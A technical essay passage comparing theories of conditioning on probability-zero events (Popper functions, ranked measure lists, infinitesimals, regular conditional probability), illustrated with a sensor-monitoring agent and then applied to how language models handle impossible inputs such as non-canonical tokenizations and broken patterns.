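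Changing the units affects only the weights of runs with a measurement. Their average weight is about 0.66 if the density is per metre and 0.0066 if it is per centimetre. Runs without a measurement have a weight of 1 in both programs. The measured runs therefore get about 40% of the total weight in the program that uses metres and less than 1% in the one that uses centimetres.

Another of Jacobs's examples, this one without a coin toss, shows the two-normals problem in ordinary working code. Two sound levels, x and y, are normally distributed with means of 10 and 15 and standard deviations of 5, and we learn that they are equal. If the program compares x with y, the average of x is 12.5. If it compares the energies exp(x) and exp(y), the average of x is 0, because using density per unit of energy gives more weight to quieter sounds.

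### Shrinking intervals or a single variable

Jacobs proposes that programmers observe an interval instead of an exact value, and state its width. The width is a constant, such as 1 centimetre, multiplied by a number ε that shrinks to zero. To calculate the limit, the software stores each weight as a number times a power of ε, and when it adds weights it keeps only the terms with the lowest power. Spohn's ranks also keep the lowest power, but they discard the number in front of it.

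This fixes the height program. Runs without a measurement have a weight of 1 and runs with one have a weight proportional to ε, so the measured runs stop contributing as ε goes to 0, and the average is 1.7 metres whichever units are used. The ratio formula gives the same average. It applies because the program conditions on "tails, or heads and a measurement of exactly 2 metres", which has probability 1/2, all of it from tails.

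Saad's objection concerns programs in which both branches contain a measurement. In one of Jacobs's programs, heads leads to a height measurement of 2 metres and tails to a weight measurement of 90 kilograms. The probability weights of both branches are proportional to ε, so the answer depends on the interval widths. Heads has a probability of about 38% with widths of 1 centimetre and 1 kilogram, and about 55% with widths of 2 centimetres and 1 kilogram. Nothing in the model of heights and weights favours either choice.

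Saad attributes the problem to the lack of a single observed variable. The events "heads and 2 metres, or tails and 90 kilograms" and "heads and 1 metre, or tails and 90 kilograms" are different but overlap, whereas a single variable can't have two values at once. The program's possible observations therefore don't form a partition, so there is nothing to average the conditional probabilities over.

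Saad also proves that limits of this kind never give a complete probability measure. Suppose a sequence of events shrinks to a zero-probability event E. E has probability zero given any event in the sequence, so in the limit E has probability zero given itself. But each event in the sequence has probability 1 in the limit, because all the later ones lie inside it. Countable additivity would then require E, their intersection, to have probability 1, not zero.

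The theorem is less damaging than it sounds because it assumes the limit must work for every event separately, including E. The statistician Johann Pfanzagl showed in 1979 that a weaker limit, which in effect compares the averages of continuous quantities, produces a regular conditional probability for almost every value if all the intervals come from one fixed variable. Saad accepts shrinking intervals in that case.

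The objection about widths is stronger, but its force depends on where the widths come from. If a tape measure reads to the nearest centimetre and a scale to the nearest kilogram, the ratio between the widths is a fact about the instruments, and a good model should include it. If a programmer picked the widths only to make the units work, Saad is right that the answer has no statistical basis.

In Saad's own approach, each program returns one observed quantity, and the program's meaning is a disintegration over that quantity's possible values. Saad derives a version of Bayes' rule that includes the missing correction factors and compares branches correctly. Suppose a coin toss determines whether a number is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 or is either 0 or 1 with equal probability. If we observe exactly 1, the density rule gives the second branch a probability of 1/3. Saad's rule correctly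 gives it probability 1, because the first branch has zero probability of producing exactly 1.

Saad's paper is mathematical and doesn't include a working programming language, and Saad knows of no existing language that fully supports the method. Supporting it is hard in practice partly because the software has to find runs that match the observation exactly, which can be difficult when the observed quantity is a complicated function of the random draws.

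### Evidence outside the model's range

None of this helps the monitoring agent. Let the variable be whether the error code appears. For tampering (T), the averaging requirement is

P(T) = P(T given no code) × 1 + P(T given code) × 0.

The main measure gives T probability zero, so P(T given no code) must be zero. The equation multiplies P(T given code) by zero, so, like the chain rule, it doesn't determine that value. Given the code, a disintegration doesn't even have to rule out the worlds in which the sensor is sound, because its defining condition can fail on a set of values with total probability zero, and the error code is such a set.

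Saad considers it uncontroversial that conditional probabilities are undefined for a discrete observation with probability zero, and says a programming language can safely ignore such observations. This makes sense if the data come from the model, as statisticians usually assume, because such an observation will then almost never occur. But the monitoring agent needs an answer because its model was wrong.

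An exact thermometer reading also has probability zero, but the readings close to it together have positive probability. If the conditional probabilities vary continuously with the reading, those nearby readings determine the conditional probability given the exact one. The error code has no nearby readings, so its conditional probability can't be determined this way.

Kolmogorov's method can also fail for continuous evidence. Suppose the model assigns probability zero to all temperatures above 60 degrees, and the thermometer reads 80. The readings near 80 together have probability zero too, so the averaging requirement constrains the agent's beliefs no more than it did after the error code. The designer could add a fallback measure that spreads its probability over temperatures from 60 to 100 degrees. The readings near 80 would then together have positive probability under that measure,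 and Kolmogorov's method would work again.

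## Are these approaches the same theory in different notation?

Popper functions, ranked lists and infinitesimals all gave the monitoring agent a probability of 0.2 for tampering after the error code. Halpern asks how far this agreement goes, and the answer depends partly on what we want the probabilities for.

We could say that two systems agree if they allow conditioning on the same events and give the same conditional probabilities. A stricter test is whether they rank all bets with real-valued payoffs in the same order. Two systems can give the same conditional probabilities and still rank some of these bets differently.

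### Finitely many outcomes

A list of measures is structured if each measure puts all its probability on a set of outcomes to which every earlier measure gives probability zero. The sensor list is structured because the main measure covers only N and O (the sensor is sound) and the fallback covers only B (broken) and T (tampered with).

Any structured list produces a Popper function if, for each condition, we take the first measure in the list that gives it positive probability and apply the ratio formula. Halpern proves that with finitely many outcomes, every Popper function comes from exactly one structured list.

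The proof recovers the list one layer at a time. We find the smallest event with probability 1, here {N, O}, and condition on it to get the main measure. Then we condition on everything outside that event to get the fallback measure, which gives B and T probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. We repeat this until nothing remains that the agent can condition on. Each layer uses up at least one outcome, so the process ends.

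Blume and colleagues stated this result without proof for systems that permit every nonempty event as a condition, and Hammond later proved it. Halpern extends it to every finite Popper space, but the extension depends on the closure conditions. Suppose an agent can condition only on pairs of worlds. When the agent conditions on the pair being compared, worlds 1 and 2 are equally likely, as are worlds 3 and 4, but world 3 is twice as likely as world 1, and world 2 is twice as likely as world 4. No pair contains another, so the chain rule never applies and the agent breaks no axiom. But combining these comparisons makes world 3 four times as likely as itself, so no list of measures can produce these probabilities. The closure conditions exclude this case because they also require probabilities conditional on the set of all four worlds.

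Lists of measures, structured or not, match infinitesimal probabilities. We have already combined the sensor's two measures this way. With three measures, we multiply them by 1 − ε − ε², ε and ε² and add the results. Each later measure has an infinitely smaller weight, so if two bets differ under an earlier measure, that difference outweighs anything the later ones contribute. The combined measure therefore ranks bets exactly as the list did, whichever infinitesimal we use.

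We go the other way by taking the standard part of every probability as the main measure, subtracting it, and scaling up the remainders to get the next layer. Suppose world 1 has probability 1/2 + ε and world 2 has 1/2 − ε. The standard parts are 1/2 and 1/2, and the remainders, divided by ε, are 1 and −1. A probability can't be negative, so we add twice the main measure, which gives 2 and 0, and rescale to 1 and 0. Adding the main measure changes no decision, because the agent uses the later measure only to break ties in the main one. The result is the tie-breaking list from earlier, with an even split followed by certainty in world 1.

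### Do Popper functions and infinitesimals "amount to the same thing"?

In 1994 the philosopher Vann McGee proved that every Popper function can be obtained by taking the standard parts of some infinitesimal measure's conditional probabilities. Conversely, the standard parts of any infinitesimal measure's conditional probabilities form a Popper function. McGee concluded that "these two approaches amount to the same thing".

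Halpern proves essentially the same theorem and adds a countably additive version. For finitely many events, we can turn the Popper function into a structured list and then into an infinitesimal measure. For infinitely many events, we do this for every finite collection of them and combine the results with an ultrafilter, as in the infinite lottery.

But Halpern doubts McGee's conclusion, because the match ignores infinitesimal differences and these can affect choices. For example, the two-world measure above and an exactly even split correspond to the same Popper function. Under both measures, each world has probability 1/2 to within an infinitesimal given both worlds, and probability 1 given that world alone. Yet an agent with the uneven measure would rather receive a dollar in world 1 than in world 2, while an agent with the even measure is indifferent.

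McGee's conclusion in *Learning the Impossible* is reasonable as a claim about learning, since no observation would make these two agents' probabilities differ by any positive real amount, but it is wrong as a claim about choice. With finitely many outcomes, Popper functions lose information only when the measures on a list overlap, so that a later measure breaks ties between outcomes the main measure already covers. The measures on the sensor list don't overlap, so we can recover the whole list from the Popper function.

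However, if we want to represent what an agent would prefer after each possible observation, systems of conditional probabilities can express some preferences that lists and infinitesimals can't. Halpern reports this point, which the economists Geir Asheim and Andrés Perea made in 2005.

### Infinitely many outcomes

The layer-by-layer proof fails for the dart because there is no smallest event with probability 1. We can always remove another point without changing the probability. Spohn found a different proof for countably additive Popper functions in *The Representation of Popper Measures*.

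Spohn sorts events into levels. Two events are on the same level if each has positive probability given that at least one of them happens. If only one has positive probability under that condition, it is infinitely more likely than the other and belongs to an earlier level.

Countable additivity rules out an endless sequence of events, each infinitely likelier than the one before. Given that at least one of them happens, each would have probability zero, because the next is infinitely likelier. By countable additivity, "at least one happens" would then have probability zero given itself, when it should have probability 1. The levels therefore have a well-defined order that starts with the likeliest. Each level also has a largest event, which contains every other event on that level except for a part that belongs to later levels. Conditioning on these largest events gives the measures on the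 list. Each countably additive Popper function has exactly one such list, which may be infinitely long.

The theorem fails without countable additivity. Halpern credits the philosopher Robert Stalnaker with an example in which someone picks a natural number and every number is equally likely. The only events are finite sets and sets that leave out only finitely many numbers.

A Popper function handles this. Given a finite set, its members are equally likely, so the probability of 1 given {1, 2, 3} is 1/3. Given a set that leaves out only finitely many numbers, every finite set has probability zero. Infinitesimals also work. Each number gets probability ε, so a set of five numbers gets 5ε and its complement gets 1 − 5ε.

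No list of probability measures can do the same. Any two numbers are equally likely given that the choice was one of them, so the first measure on the list that gives some number a positive probability must give every number that same probability. The total would then exceed 1.

Another of Halpern's examples makes each number infinitely likelier than all the smaller ones. Given {3, 8, 20}, the number 20 has probability 1. A list of measures would need the measure for 20 before the measure for 8, the measure for 21 before the measure for 20, and so on without end, so there would be no first one among the measures for single numbers.

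Looser lists can handle both cases. In 1956 Rényi allowed measures with an infinite total, such as one that counts the members of a set. In 1976 van Fraassen allowed each measure to cover only some of the events, so one measure could be uniform over the numbers up to 10, another over the numbers up to 11, and so on. The drawback, as Spohn points out, is that van Fraassen's lists are not unique.

Countable additivity makes lists match Popper functions, but it doesn't make them match infinitesimals. Every list still has an equivalent infinitesimal measure, though not the reverse. Halpern's counterexample gives a series of worlds the probabilities

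1/2 + ε, 1/4 − ε, 1/8 + ε/2, 1/16 − ε/2, 1/32 + ε/4, …

The real parts shrink much faster than the infinitesimal parts. In the two-world case we removed a negative remainder by adding twice the main measure. Here we would have to add 4 times the main measure to fix the second world, 8 times to fix the fourth and 16 times to fix the sixth, so no single multiple works for every world.

### Splitting each world into infinitely many points

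The infinitesimal theory of Benci and colleagues requires more than McGee's theorem provides. Every possible event must have a positive probability equal to the sum, in a special sense, of the probabilities of its outcomes, however many there are. Brickhill and Horsten (2018) prove in *Triangulating Non-Archimedean Probability* that Popper functions still match infinitesimal probabilities of this kind, up to infinitesimal differences.

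In this theory each outcome has a positive real weight, so no single outcome can be infinitely less likely than another. If N and B were single outcomes, B couldn't have an infinitesimal probability while N had 0.9. Brickhill and Horsten therefore replace each world with an infinite set of points. They then consider finite samples of points and let the samples grow, as in the infinite lottery.

For the sensor, points in N, O, B and T have weights 0.9, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2. Every sample contains n points from each of N and O, and m points from each of B and T, with n greater than m². Given B or T, the probability of T is 0.2m / (0.8m + 0.2m) = 0.2 in every sample. The probability of B or T is m/(n + m), which is less than 1/m, so it becomes infinitesimal in the limit.

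They also show that these infinitesimal probabilities have a lexicographic form, and conclude that all three approaches are "in a good sense interchangeable". This is compatible with the natural-number example because, in their lexicographic form, each event's probability is its own sequence of real numbers, each at a smaller level of infinitesimal than the last. We can use these sequences to compare two events, but they don't give an agent a series of probability measures to fall back on.

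Brickhill and Horsten compare this agreement to the history of the concept of an algorithm, where the equivalence of several definitions gave people confidence that they had captured the right idea. The comparison seems to overstate the agreement, because those definitions agree exactly on what an algorithm can compute, whereas Popper functions and infinitesimals agree only after we discard the differences that broke the tie between two worlds.

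### Independence

Two events are independent if learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. With ordinary probabilities, this means that the probability of both is the product of their separate probabilities. Halpern shows that these two conditions need not be equivalent after a surprise, even with only four worlds.

Suppose there are two sensors, and compare two infinitesimal measures:

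| World | Measure 1 | Measure 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both work | 1 − 2ε + ε² | 1 − 2ε + ε³ |
| Only sensor A is broken | ε − ε² | ε − ε³ |
| Only sensor B is broken | ε − ε² | ε − ε³ |
| Both are broken | ε² | ε³ |

Each sensor has probability ε of being broken under either measure. The failures are independent only if the probability that both sensors are broken is ε², which is true under measure 1 but not under measure 2. Yet the two measures rank all real-valued bets in the same order and correspond to the same list and the same Popper function, so we can't tell from either one which measure was meant.

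For Popper functions, we can instead call one event independent of another if learning that the second occurred doesn't change the probability of the first. But this relation can hold in one direction only. For example, learning that sensor A is broken leaves the probability that both sensors are broken at 0, while learning that both are broken raises the probability that A is broken from 0 to 1.

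Even checking both directions may not be enough. We can put another of Halpern's examples in terms of one sensor and a camera:

| | Camera works | Camera has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor sound | 1 − 3ε − 3ε² | ε |
| Sensor broken | ε | ε² |
| Sensor tampered with | ε | 2ε² |

Finding out the exact state of either device changes the probabilities for the other by at most an infinitesimal, so the two look independent. But suppose an error code shows that the sensor is either broken or tampered with. The probability of tampering is then about 1/2, and learning that the camera has also failed raises it to 2/3, so the camera is now evidence about tampering. Halpern therefore defines approximate independence more strictly, so that it must also hold after we narrow down the possible states of each device.

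Hammond has a related argument for infinitesimals. Someone who models several independent devices should be able to work out their joint probabilities from the separate ones. Let sensor A be broken with probability ε, and let sensor B be broken with probability ε, 3ε or ε². Taken alone, sensor B has the same list in all three cases, with "works" first and "broken" second. But given that at least one sensor is broken, the probability that B is broken is about 1/2, 3/4 or 0 in the three cases, so we can't work it out from the separate lists. Hammond concludes that we need probabilities we can multiply and divide, as we can with infinitesimals.

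Infinitesimals are useful when building a large model out of independent parts, because they let you record how likely each part is to fail relative to the others. They add nothing useful for an agent with a single sensor and four worlds.

### Where regular conditional probability fits

The three approaches above let a designer choose what the agent will believe after a surprise, as long as the choices are coherent. Regular conditional probability instead derives the conditional probabilities from the original measure, by requiring them to average back to it. Spohn accepts that this meets most of the needs of applied mathematics, but doesn't consider it a fundamental solution, because it determines them only "almost uniquely".

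We can combine regular conditional probability with a ranked list, as when we gave each point on the dart's line its own fallback measure. That list is structured, so it produces a Popper function. But we have to order the points, and the order matters. Given that the dart landed at 1/4 or 3/4, the agent uses whichever point's fallback comes first and becomes certain that the dart landed there.

Hájek's answer was that if the dart hit one of two points, each has probability 1/2. We can't give that answer for every pair of points and also keep countable additivity. Given that the dart hit one of an infinite sequence of different points, they would all have to be equally likely, and their probabilities couldn't add up to 1.

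Pruss (2013), in *Popper probability functions*, finds a similar obstacle for curves in a square. No countably additive Popper function can make equal lengths of every smooth curve of finite length equally probable, given that a point lies on that curve. The problem is that the square can contain a spiral of infinite length. Given that the point is on the spiral, any finite stretch must have probability zero, because it is a vanishing fraction of longer and longer stretches. Countably many such stretches make up the whole spiral, so its probability given itself would be zero instead of one.

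Regular conditional probability avoids both problems because it gives answers only for the values of a chosen variable.

The table compares the four approaches:

| | Popper functions | Lexicographic systems | Infinitesimals | Regular conditional probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What is basic** | Conditional probability | An ordered list of measures | One measure with infinitesimal values | An ordinary measure and a variable |
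| **Conditions covered** | Every permitted condition, which can include all nonempty events | Events with positive probability under some measure on the list | Events with a probability above zero, however small | Values of the chosen variable |
| **Is the answer unique?** | Yes, once we have the function, but ordinary probabilities don't determine it | Yes, once we have the list | Yes, once we have the measure | Only up to a set of values with total probability zero |
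| **Additivity** | Finite, with countable additivity optional | Finite, with countable additivity optional | Finite, with infinite sums needing a special definition | Countable |
| **What the agent must specify in advance** | Coherent probabilities for zero-probability conditions | The fallback measures and their order | The relative sizes of the infinitesimals and, for some infinite cases, an ultrafilter | The variable and, for an answer at a single value, a further rule such as continuity |

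## What does a trained model do after an input its training data made impossible?

The designer of the monitoring agent had to choose a probability of tampering for the agent to use after an error code. Nobody has to make such a choice for a language model, because it calculates probabilities for what comes next after any text, even text that could never have appeared in its training data.

### Why the ratio formula never fails over strings

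A language model predicts each token in a text from the ones before it. Tokens are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed list, and a program called a tokenizer splits the text into them. Most current models are transformers, networks in which each position can use information from earlier positions through a mechanism called attention.

At each step the network gives every token on the list a score, which can be any real number. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

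P(token) = exp(score of that token) / (sum of exp(score) over all tokens)

Suppose a model predicts the next entry in the monitoring agent's sensor log, with scores of 4 for "shut", 2 for "open" and −6 for "error". Softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.00004. The exponential of a real number is always positive, so no token gets zero probability.

The probability of a string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. These factors are all positive, so every finite string the model can accept has a positive probability. This regularity over strings requires no infinitesimals, because there are only countably many finite strings.

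After an input that was impossible in training, a trained model still gives a definite probability for the next entry, even though that probability is undefined under the distribution that generated the training data. For example, if a sensor could never have logged an error code during training, that distribution gives "error" probability zero, so its probability for the next entry given "error" is 0/0.

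The software around the network can still give a token a probability of exactly zero. A program that must produce valid computer code can mask a forbidden token by setting its score to minus infinity, which softmax turns into zero. Many programs also sample only from the most probable tokens, such as the top 50, which excludes all the others. Rounding can also produce zeros, since a program that uses 16-bit numbers stores a probability of 0 for any token whose score is at least 20 below the highest score.

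When a sampler sets a token's probability to zero, the model can't write that token, but a user can still type it. The network then calculates probabilities for the next token as usual. Together, the network and sampler therefore have conditional probabilities given events to which they assign probability zero, as a Popper function does.

### A probable sentence and a believed one

A model can give every string a positive probability and still treat some events as impossible. Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, illustrate the difference between string and event probabilities with a coin biased towards heads. When a model continues a sentence about the toss, its probability for "heads" will reflect how often people write that word, which may not match the coin's bias. A model meant to predict the toss correctly should always answer "heads", so its probability for that word should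 approach 1. To get the coin's bias, Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to state a probability in its answer.

Language models reportedly tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers rarely say that a banana is yellow. The sentence "The moon is made of green cheese" also has a fair probability, since people often quote it. Whether a model distinguishes degrees of implausibility among claims is a separate question from how much probability it assigns to the sentences.

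### Why training leaves the answer open

Training adjusts the network to reduce its loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. If P is the distribution behind the data and q is the model, the expected loss is

L(q) = −Σ P(context and next token) × log q(next token given context),

where the sum covers every context and every next token. If a context has probability zero, then so does that context followed by any token. All of its terms are zero, and it adds nothing to the loss.

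Suppose a log would follow a certain error code with a diagnosis, "broken" or "tampered", but the code has probability zero under P. One model gives "tampered" a probability of 0.2 after the code, and another gives it 0.99. If the models agree everywhere else, they have the same expected loss, and no amount of data from P can distinguish them. Pruss's mixing result showed that the axioms for Popper functions also allow different probabilities after an event of probability zero.

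Training lowers the model's score for the code "error", because any probability the model gives it after an ordinary entry takes probability away from entries that do occur. But the model gets no direct training on what should follow the code.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) make this argument about language models in *Position* and test it on an artificial language. Each string has some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aaabbb. The strings obey two rules: there are as many a's as b's, and no a comes after a b. The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it has probability zero, but adding two b's would still satisfy the first.

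When a transformer trained on this language was given impossible prompts of eight letters, its completions kept the equal-numbers rule 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 training runs. Two more models were trained with extra examples that taught either good or bad completions of impossible prompts. All three models reached the same minimal test loss, but they differed widely in how often they kept the rule.

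The same problem arises when a context has a tiny positive probability. If a context has probability 10^-9 and two models differ there by 10 units of loss, their expected losses differ by only 10^-8. Reizinger and colleagues prove a related result about in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Under their assumptions, for any distribution with this ability, there is another with arbitrarily close expected loss that gets the task wrong on sufficiently long prompts. The difference between zero and a tiny positive probability hardly matters for training loss, although in the theories of surprise it can determine whether an agent keeps its main measure.

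### What settles the answer instead

The same network parameters produce the response to every context, so training on possible contexts also changes the responses to impossible ones. The direction of the change depends partly on the architecture, as Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, found when they compared transformers with other kinds of network. LSTMs are an older design that processes text one token at a time, and Mamba is a newer alternative to the transformer. The table gives the percentage of impossible prompts after which the completed string still obeyed the unbroken rule:

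| Language | Random letters | Transformer | LSTM | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a's, then equally many b's | 15 | 66 | 38 | 30 |
| a's, b's and c's in equal numbers, in order | 0.3 | 19 | 7 | 10 |
| Two kinds of nested bracket | 13 | 98 | 54 | 64 |
| b's, then an even number of a's | 50 | 7 | 100 | 96 |

These are the best values each network reached during training, so they somewhat overstate the networks' performance. The transformer in the last row also failed on most ordinary prompts from that language, managing an even number of a's after only 16% of them.

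Networks with the same architecture can also give different outputs for the same input. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. The correct answers fitted two rules, one requiring equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and the other requiring proper nesting, because every training string satisfied both or neither. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind.

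The researchers then tested the models on strings such as ")(", which has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but isn't properly nested. Some models followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule. Models with one layer never learned the nesting rule. For models with two or three layers, the rule they followed depended on the training settings and the random seed.

A few one-layer models followed neither rule on these strings and accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. They can't have used this rule on ordinary strings, because it would wrongly accept half of the ones a model should reject. Li and colleagues suspect that the models learned the rule early in training and later learned to suppress it only on ordinary inputs. If so, these models have something like a fallback measure that nobody designed, since they use a cruder rule on inputs where the main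 one has had no training. This behavior appeared only in models trained without weight decay, a penalty on large parameters.

Mészáros and colleagues also ask what a rational predictor should do after an impossible prompt. Their ideal predictor averages the predictions of every computable list of conditional probabilities, weighting each list by its simplicity and by how well it predicted the training data. The lists include probabilities given impossible prompts. They start from conditional probabilities, as the definition of Popper functions does, because many lists agree on all the unconditional probabilities but differ after impossible prompts.

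No computer can run this predictor exactly, but it offers a reason to keep the unbroken rule if that rule is part of the simplest explanation of the data. However, simplicity here means the length of the shortest program, which depends on the programming language. Enough data makes the choice of language unimportant for possible prompts, but the choice can still matter for impossible prompts however much data the predictor is given.

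### Ordinary text split in the wrong places

The tokenizers of real language models exclude a large class of inputs from training. A tokenizer normally splits a given text in only one way, although its list of tokens would allow many others. For example, it might always treat "cat" as one token, even though "c" and "at" are also on the list. A split the tokenizer would never produce is called a non-canonical tokenization.

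*Understanding and Mitigating Tokenization Bias in Language Models* (Phan, Havasi and colleagues, 2024) gives a minimal example. The text consists of the letters A and B, and each letter's probability depends only on the letter before it. The tokens are AA, A and B, and the tokenizer always takes the longest one that fits, so it splits AAAB into AA, A and B. Unless the text ends there, a token A is always followed by the letter B, because the tokenizer would have combined two A's into AA. The token A can therefore never follow another token A.

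Suppose that B follows A with probability 0.3. The true probability that the next letter is B then depends on the tokens:

| Tokens so far | Probability that B comes next |
|---|---|
| AA | 0.3 |
| A | 1 |
| A, A | undefined |

The first and last rows spell the same text. Phan and colleagues prove that any token sequence the tokenizer wouldn't produce has probability zero, and that the true conditional probability given such a sequence is undefined. They warn that models may not work as expected on such sequences.

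Unlike the error code, "A, A" has an obvious sensible answer. The text is AA, so the probability of B should be 0.3. We can therefore check whether a model generalizes correctly to non-canonical input by comparing its answers with those it gives when the same text is split normally.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, did this with three models on 20 English benchmarks, which included science questions, mathematics and reading comprehension. They split the prompts either at random or into single characters. On average, the models kept most of their usual scores:

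| Model | Score kept with random splits | Score kept with single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Some scores fell much more than average. OLMo's score on a set of easy science questions dropped from 85% to 36% when the researchers split the text into characters. But some unusual splits helped. Llama's tokenizer groups the digits of a long number in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right instead, Llama's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

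They also tested how Llama interprets such input. Both the base model, which has only learned to continue text, and the instruction-tuned version correctly repeated an oddly split word more than 90% of the time when asked. The models then had to pick the misspelt word from a pair in which the other word was correctly spelt but oddly split. The base model was right 48% of the time and the tuned model 56%, where guessing would give 50%. The models recognise the oddly split word but seem to treat it as misspelt.

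The mistake is reasonable because, in training, common words split into small pieces were usually misspelt. The models therefore treat the impossible input like the most similar possible one. This generalization plays the same role as continuity did for exact thermometer readings.

Given a question split into characters, a base model tends to imitate the supposed errors (one answer began "I aam glade tio hear"), while an instruction-tuned model usually replies in fluent English. Zheng and colleagues traced this difference to the stage of training that uses pairs of instructions and responses, and specifically to the clear marker between the two. When they removed the markers from a small model's training, the share of its output made up of common English words fell from 79% to 7%. Both kinds of model seem to interpret the input in the same way, but only the tuned one has learned that its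 reply needn't match the style of the prompt.

The results are worse outside English. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) tested three models on six tasks in 27 languages. Random splits reduced the average score by 24% for Llama-3.1-8B, 11% for Qwen3-8B and 10% for Gemma-3-12B. Splitting the text into characters reduced it by 41%, 16% and 21% respectively. In the English study, random splits reduced the same Llama model's score by only about 12%, although that study used different tasks and a different method of choosing splits.

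Performance generally fell more in languages that the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces. The losses largely remained when Ghosh and Jyothi used non-canonical splits of almost the same length as the normal ones, so longer inputs don't explain them. They also found that random splits generally reduced performance more on short-answer tasks than on multiple-choice ones. Zheng and colleagues had found the reverse in English, and had suggested that a model recovers as it begins to condition on its own normally split output. The newer results make that explanation less convincing.

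Further training on several splits of each example gives some of these inputs positive probability, but when Ghosh and Jyothi tried it with Qwen3-8B, the model got better at the task without becoming noticeably less sensitive to the split. Their best method raised accuracy on randomly split science questions from 71.8% to 74.8%. Accuracy on normally split questions also rose, from 78.3% to 81.8%, so the relative loss from random splitting stayed at about 8.6%.

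### A repeating pattern that breaks

We rarely know the true probabilities in natural text. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model on sequences generated by a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between hidden states and emits a token at each step. An ideal observer keeps a belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate this with a process that endlessly repeats 0, then 1, then a random bit. An observer who doesn't know where the sequence started gives each position in the cycle probability 1/3. The first 0 it sees is either the fixed 0, with probability 1/3, or a random bit that came up 0, with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. Rescaling turns these into 2/3 and 1/3. The updates continue as follows:

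| Seen so far | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Random bit is next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 00 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 000 | 0/0 | 0/0 | 0/0 |

After 00, the observer is certain that a 1 comes next. A third 0 is impossible, and the update fails.

As before, a sensible belief after 000 depends on the fallback. If the observer suspects one of the three symbols was an error, and each was equally likely to be wrong, the probabilities return to 1/3 each and another 0 has probability 1/2. If it suspects the source is stuck, it should expect another 0.

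Shai and colleagues looked for belief states inside small transformers trained on two other processes by fitting a linear map from each network's activations to the correct belief states. For a three-state process called Mess3, the correct belief states form a fractal, and the same shape appeared in the activations.

The second process emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 exactly when the first two differ. Some of its belief states give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions further ahead, and the network represented these states differently. Distances between its representations matched distances between the correct belief states closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and differences in next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). Shai and colleagues say that they didn't directly test whether the network performs Bayesian updating.

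All of this concerns possible strings. Mess3 can't be used to test what happens after an impossible one, because each of its states can emit every token. The second process could be used, because it can't produce some strings, such as 00100, which breaks the rule for the third bit wherever the groups of three begin. No published experiment seems to have given a trained transformer such a string and examined the resulting belief state.

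Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, offer a clue about what might happen. They found that attention in transformers trained on Mess3 approximates Bayesian updating by starting from the prior and adding a separate correction for each earlier token. Each correction is the belief given that token alone minus the prior. Because the corrections are added, the result never becomes 0/0.

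When we apply their formula to 000 in the repeating process, the corrections for the three zeros cancel exactly, leaving 1/3 for each position. This is the same answer as if one symbol had been an error, but the match may be a coincidence, because the formula is inaccurate even after the possible string 00. There it gives a probability of only 2/3 that a fixed 1 comes next, when the correct value is 1. In the Mess3 networks, later processing brought the activations close to the correct belief states. After 000 there is no correct belief state, so we can't infer from the formula what the finished network would predict.

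Larger models also track belief states, even for processes that appear only in the prompt. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences of 20,000 tokens from 40 hidden Markov models. Linear maps recovered the belief states with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99.

In one experiment, researchers replaced the belief state inside the network with one that contradicted the tokens in the prompt. The predictions shifted towards the new belief state, most reliably when the researchers intervened in the last third of the layers. When they intervened in earlier layers, the network often restored the original belief state. So a network can use a belief state that its input rules out, at least when researchers insert it. However, each inserted belief state was one that some other possible string would have produced.

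A general-purpose model might also respond to 000 differently from a small transformer trained only on the repeating process. The general-purpose model has to infer the process from its prompt, so after thousands of tokens that fit the cycle, a third 0 could be evidence that it inferred the wrong one. The small transformer was trained on no other process, so it is better suited to testing what a network does after an input whose probability was exactly zero.

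## Which theory fits how language models treat claims they find all but impossible?

Training data may often mention a claim, such as that light travels more slowly than sound, without giving any reason to believe it. A language model gives the sentence a positive probability, as it does every string. The four theories differ on a separate question, namely what it would take for the model to accept the claim.

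### What each theory predicts

Suppose a model is almost sure that nobody has tampered with a sensor. If it gives tampering a tiny but nonzero prior probability, enough ordinary evidence will overcome that prior. Odds of one in a million become even after six reports that are each ten times more likely under tampering, and each report raises the log odds by the same amount.

Under a ranked list or an infinitesimal prior, no number of such reports makes the model switch if a sound sensor could have produced them. It switches only when something contradicts its main view outright, as the error code does. Ortoleva's threshold rule also allows a sudden switch without a contradiction, once the reports become improbable enough.

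Popper functions require answers about nested conditions, such as "breakage or tampering" within "breakage, tampering or jamming", to obey the chain rule. Tiny real priors and the ranked lists that match Popper functions obey this rule too, so finding that a model's answers follow it wouldn't favour Popper functions, but finding a violation would count against all three.

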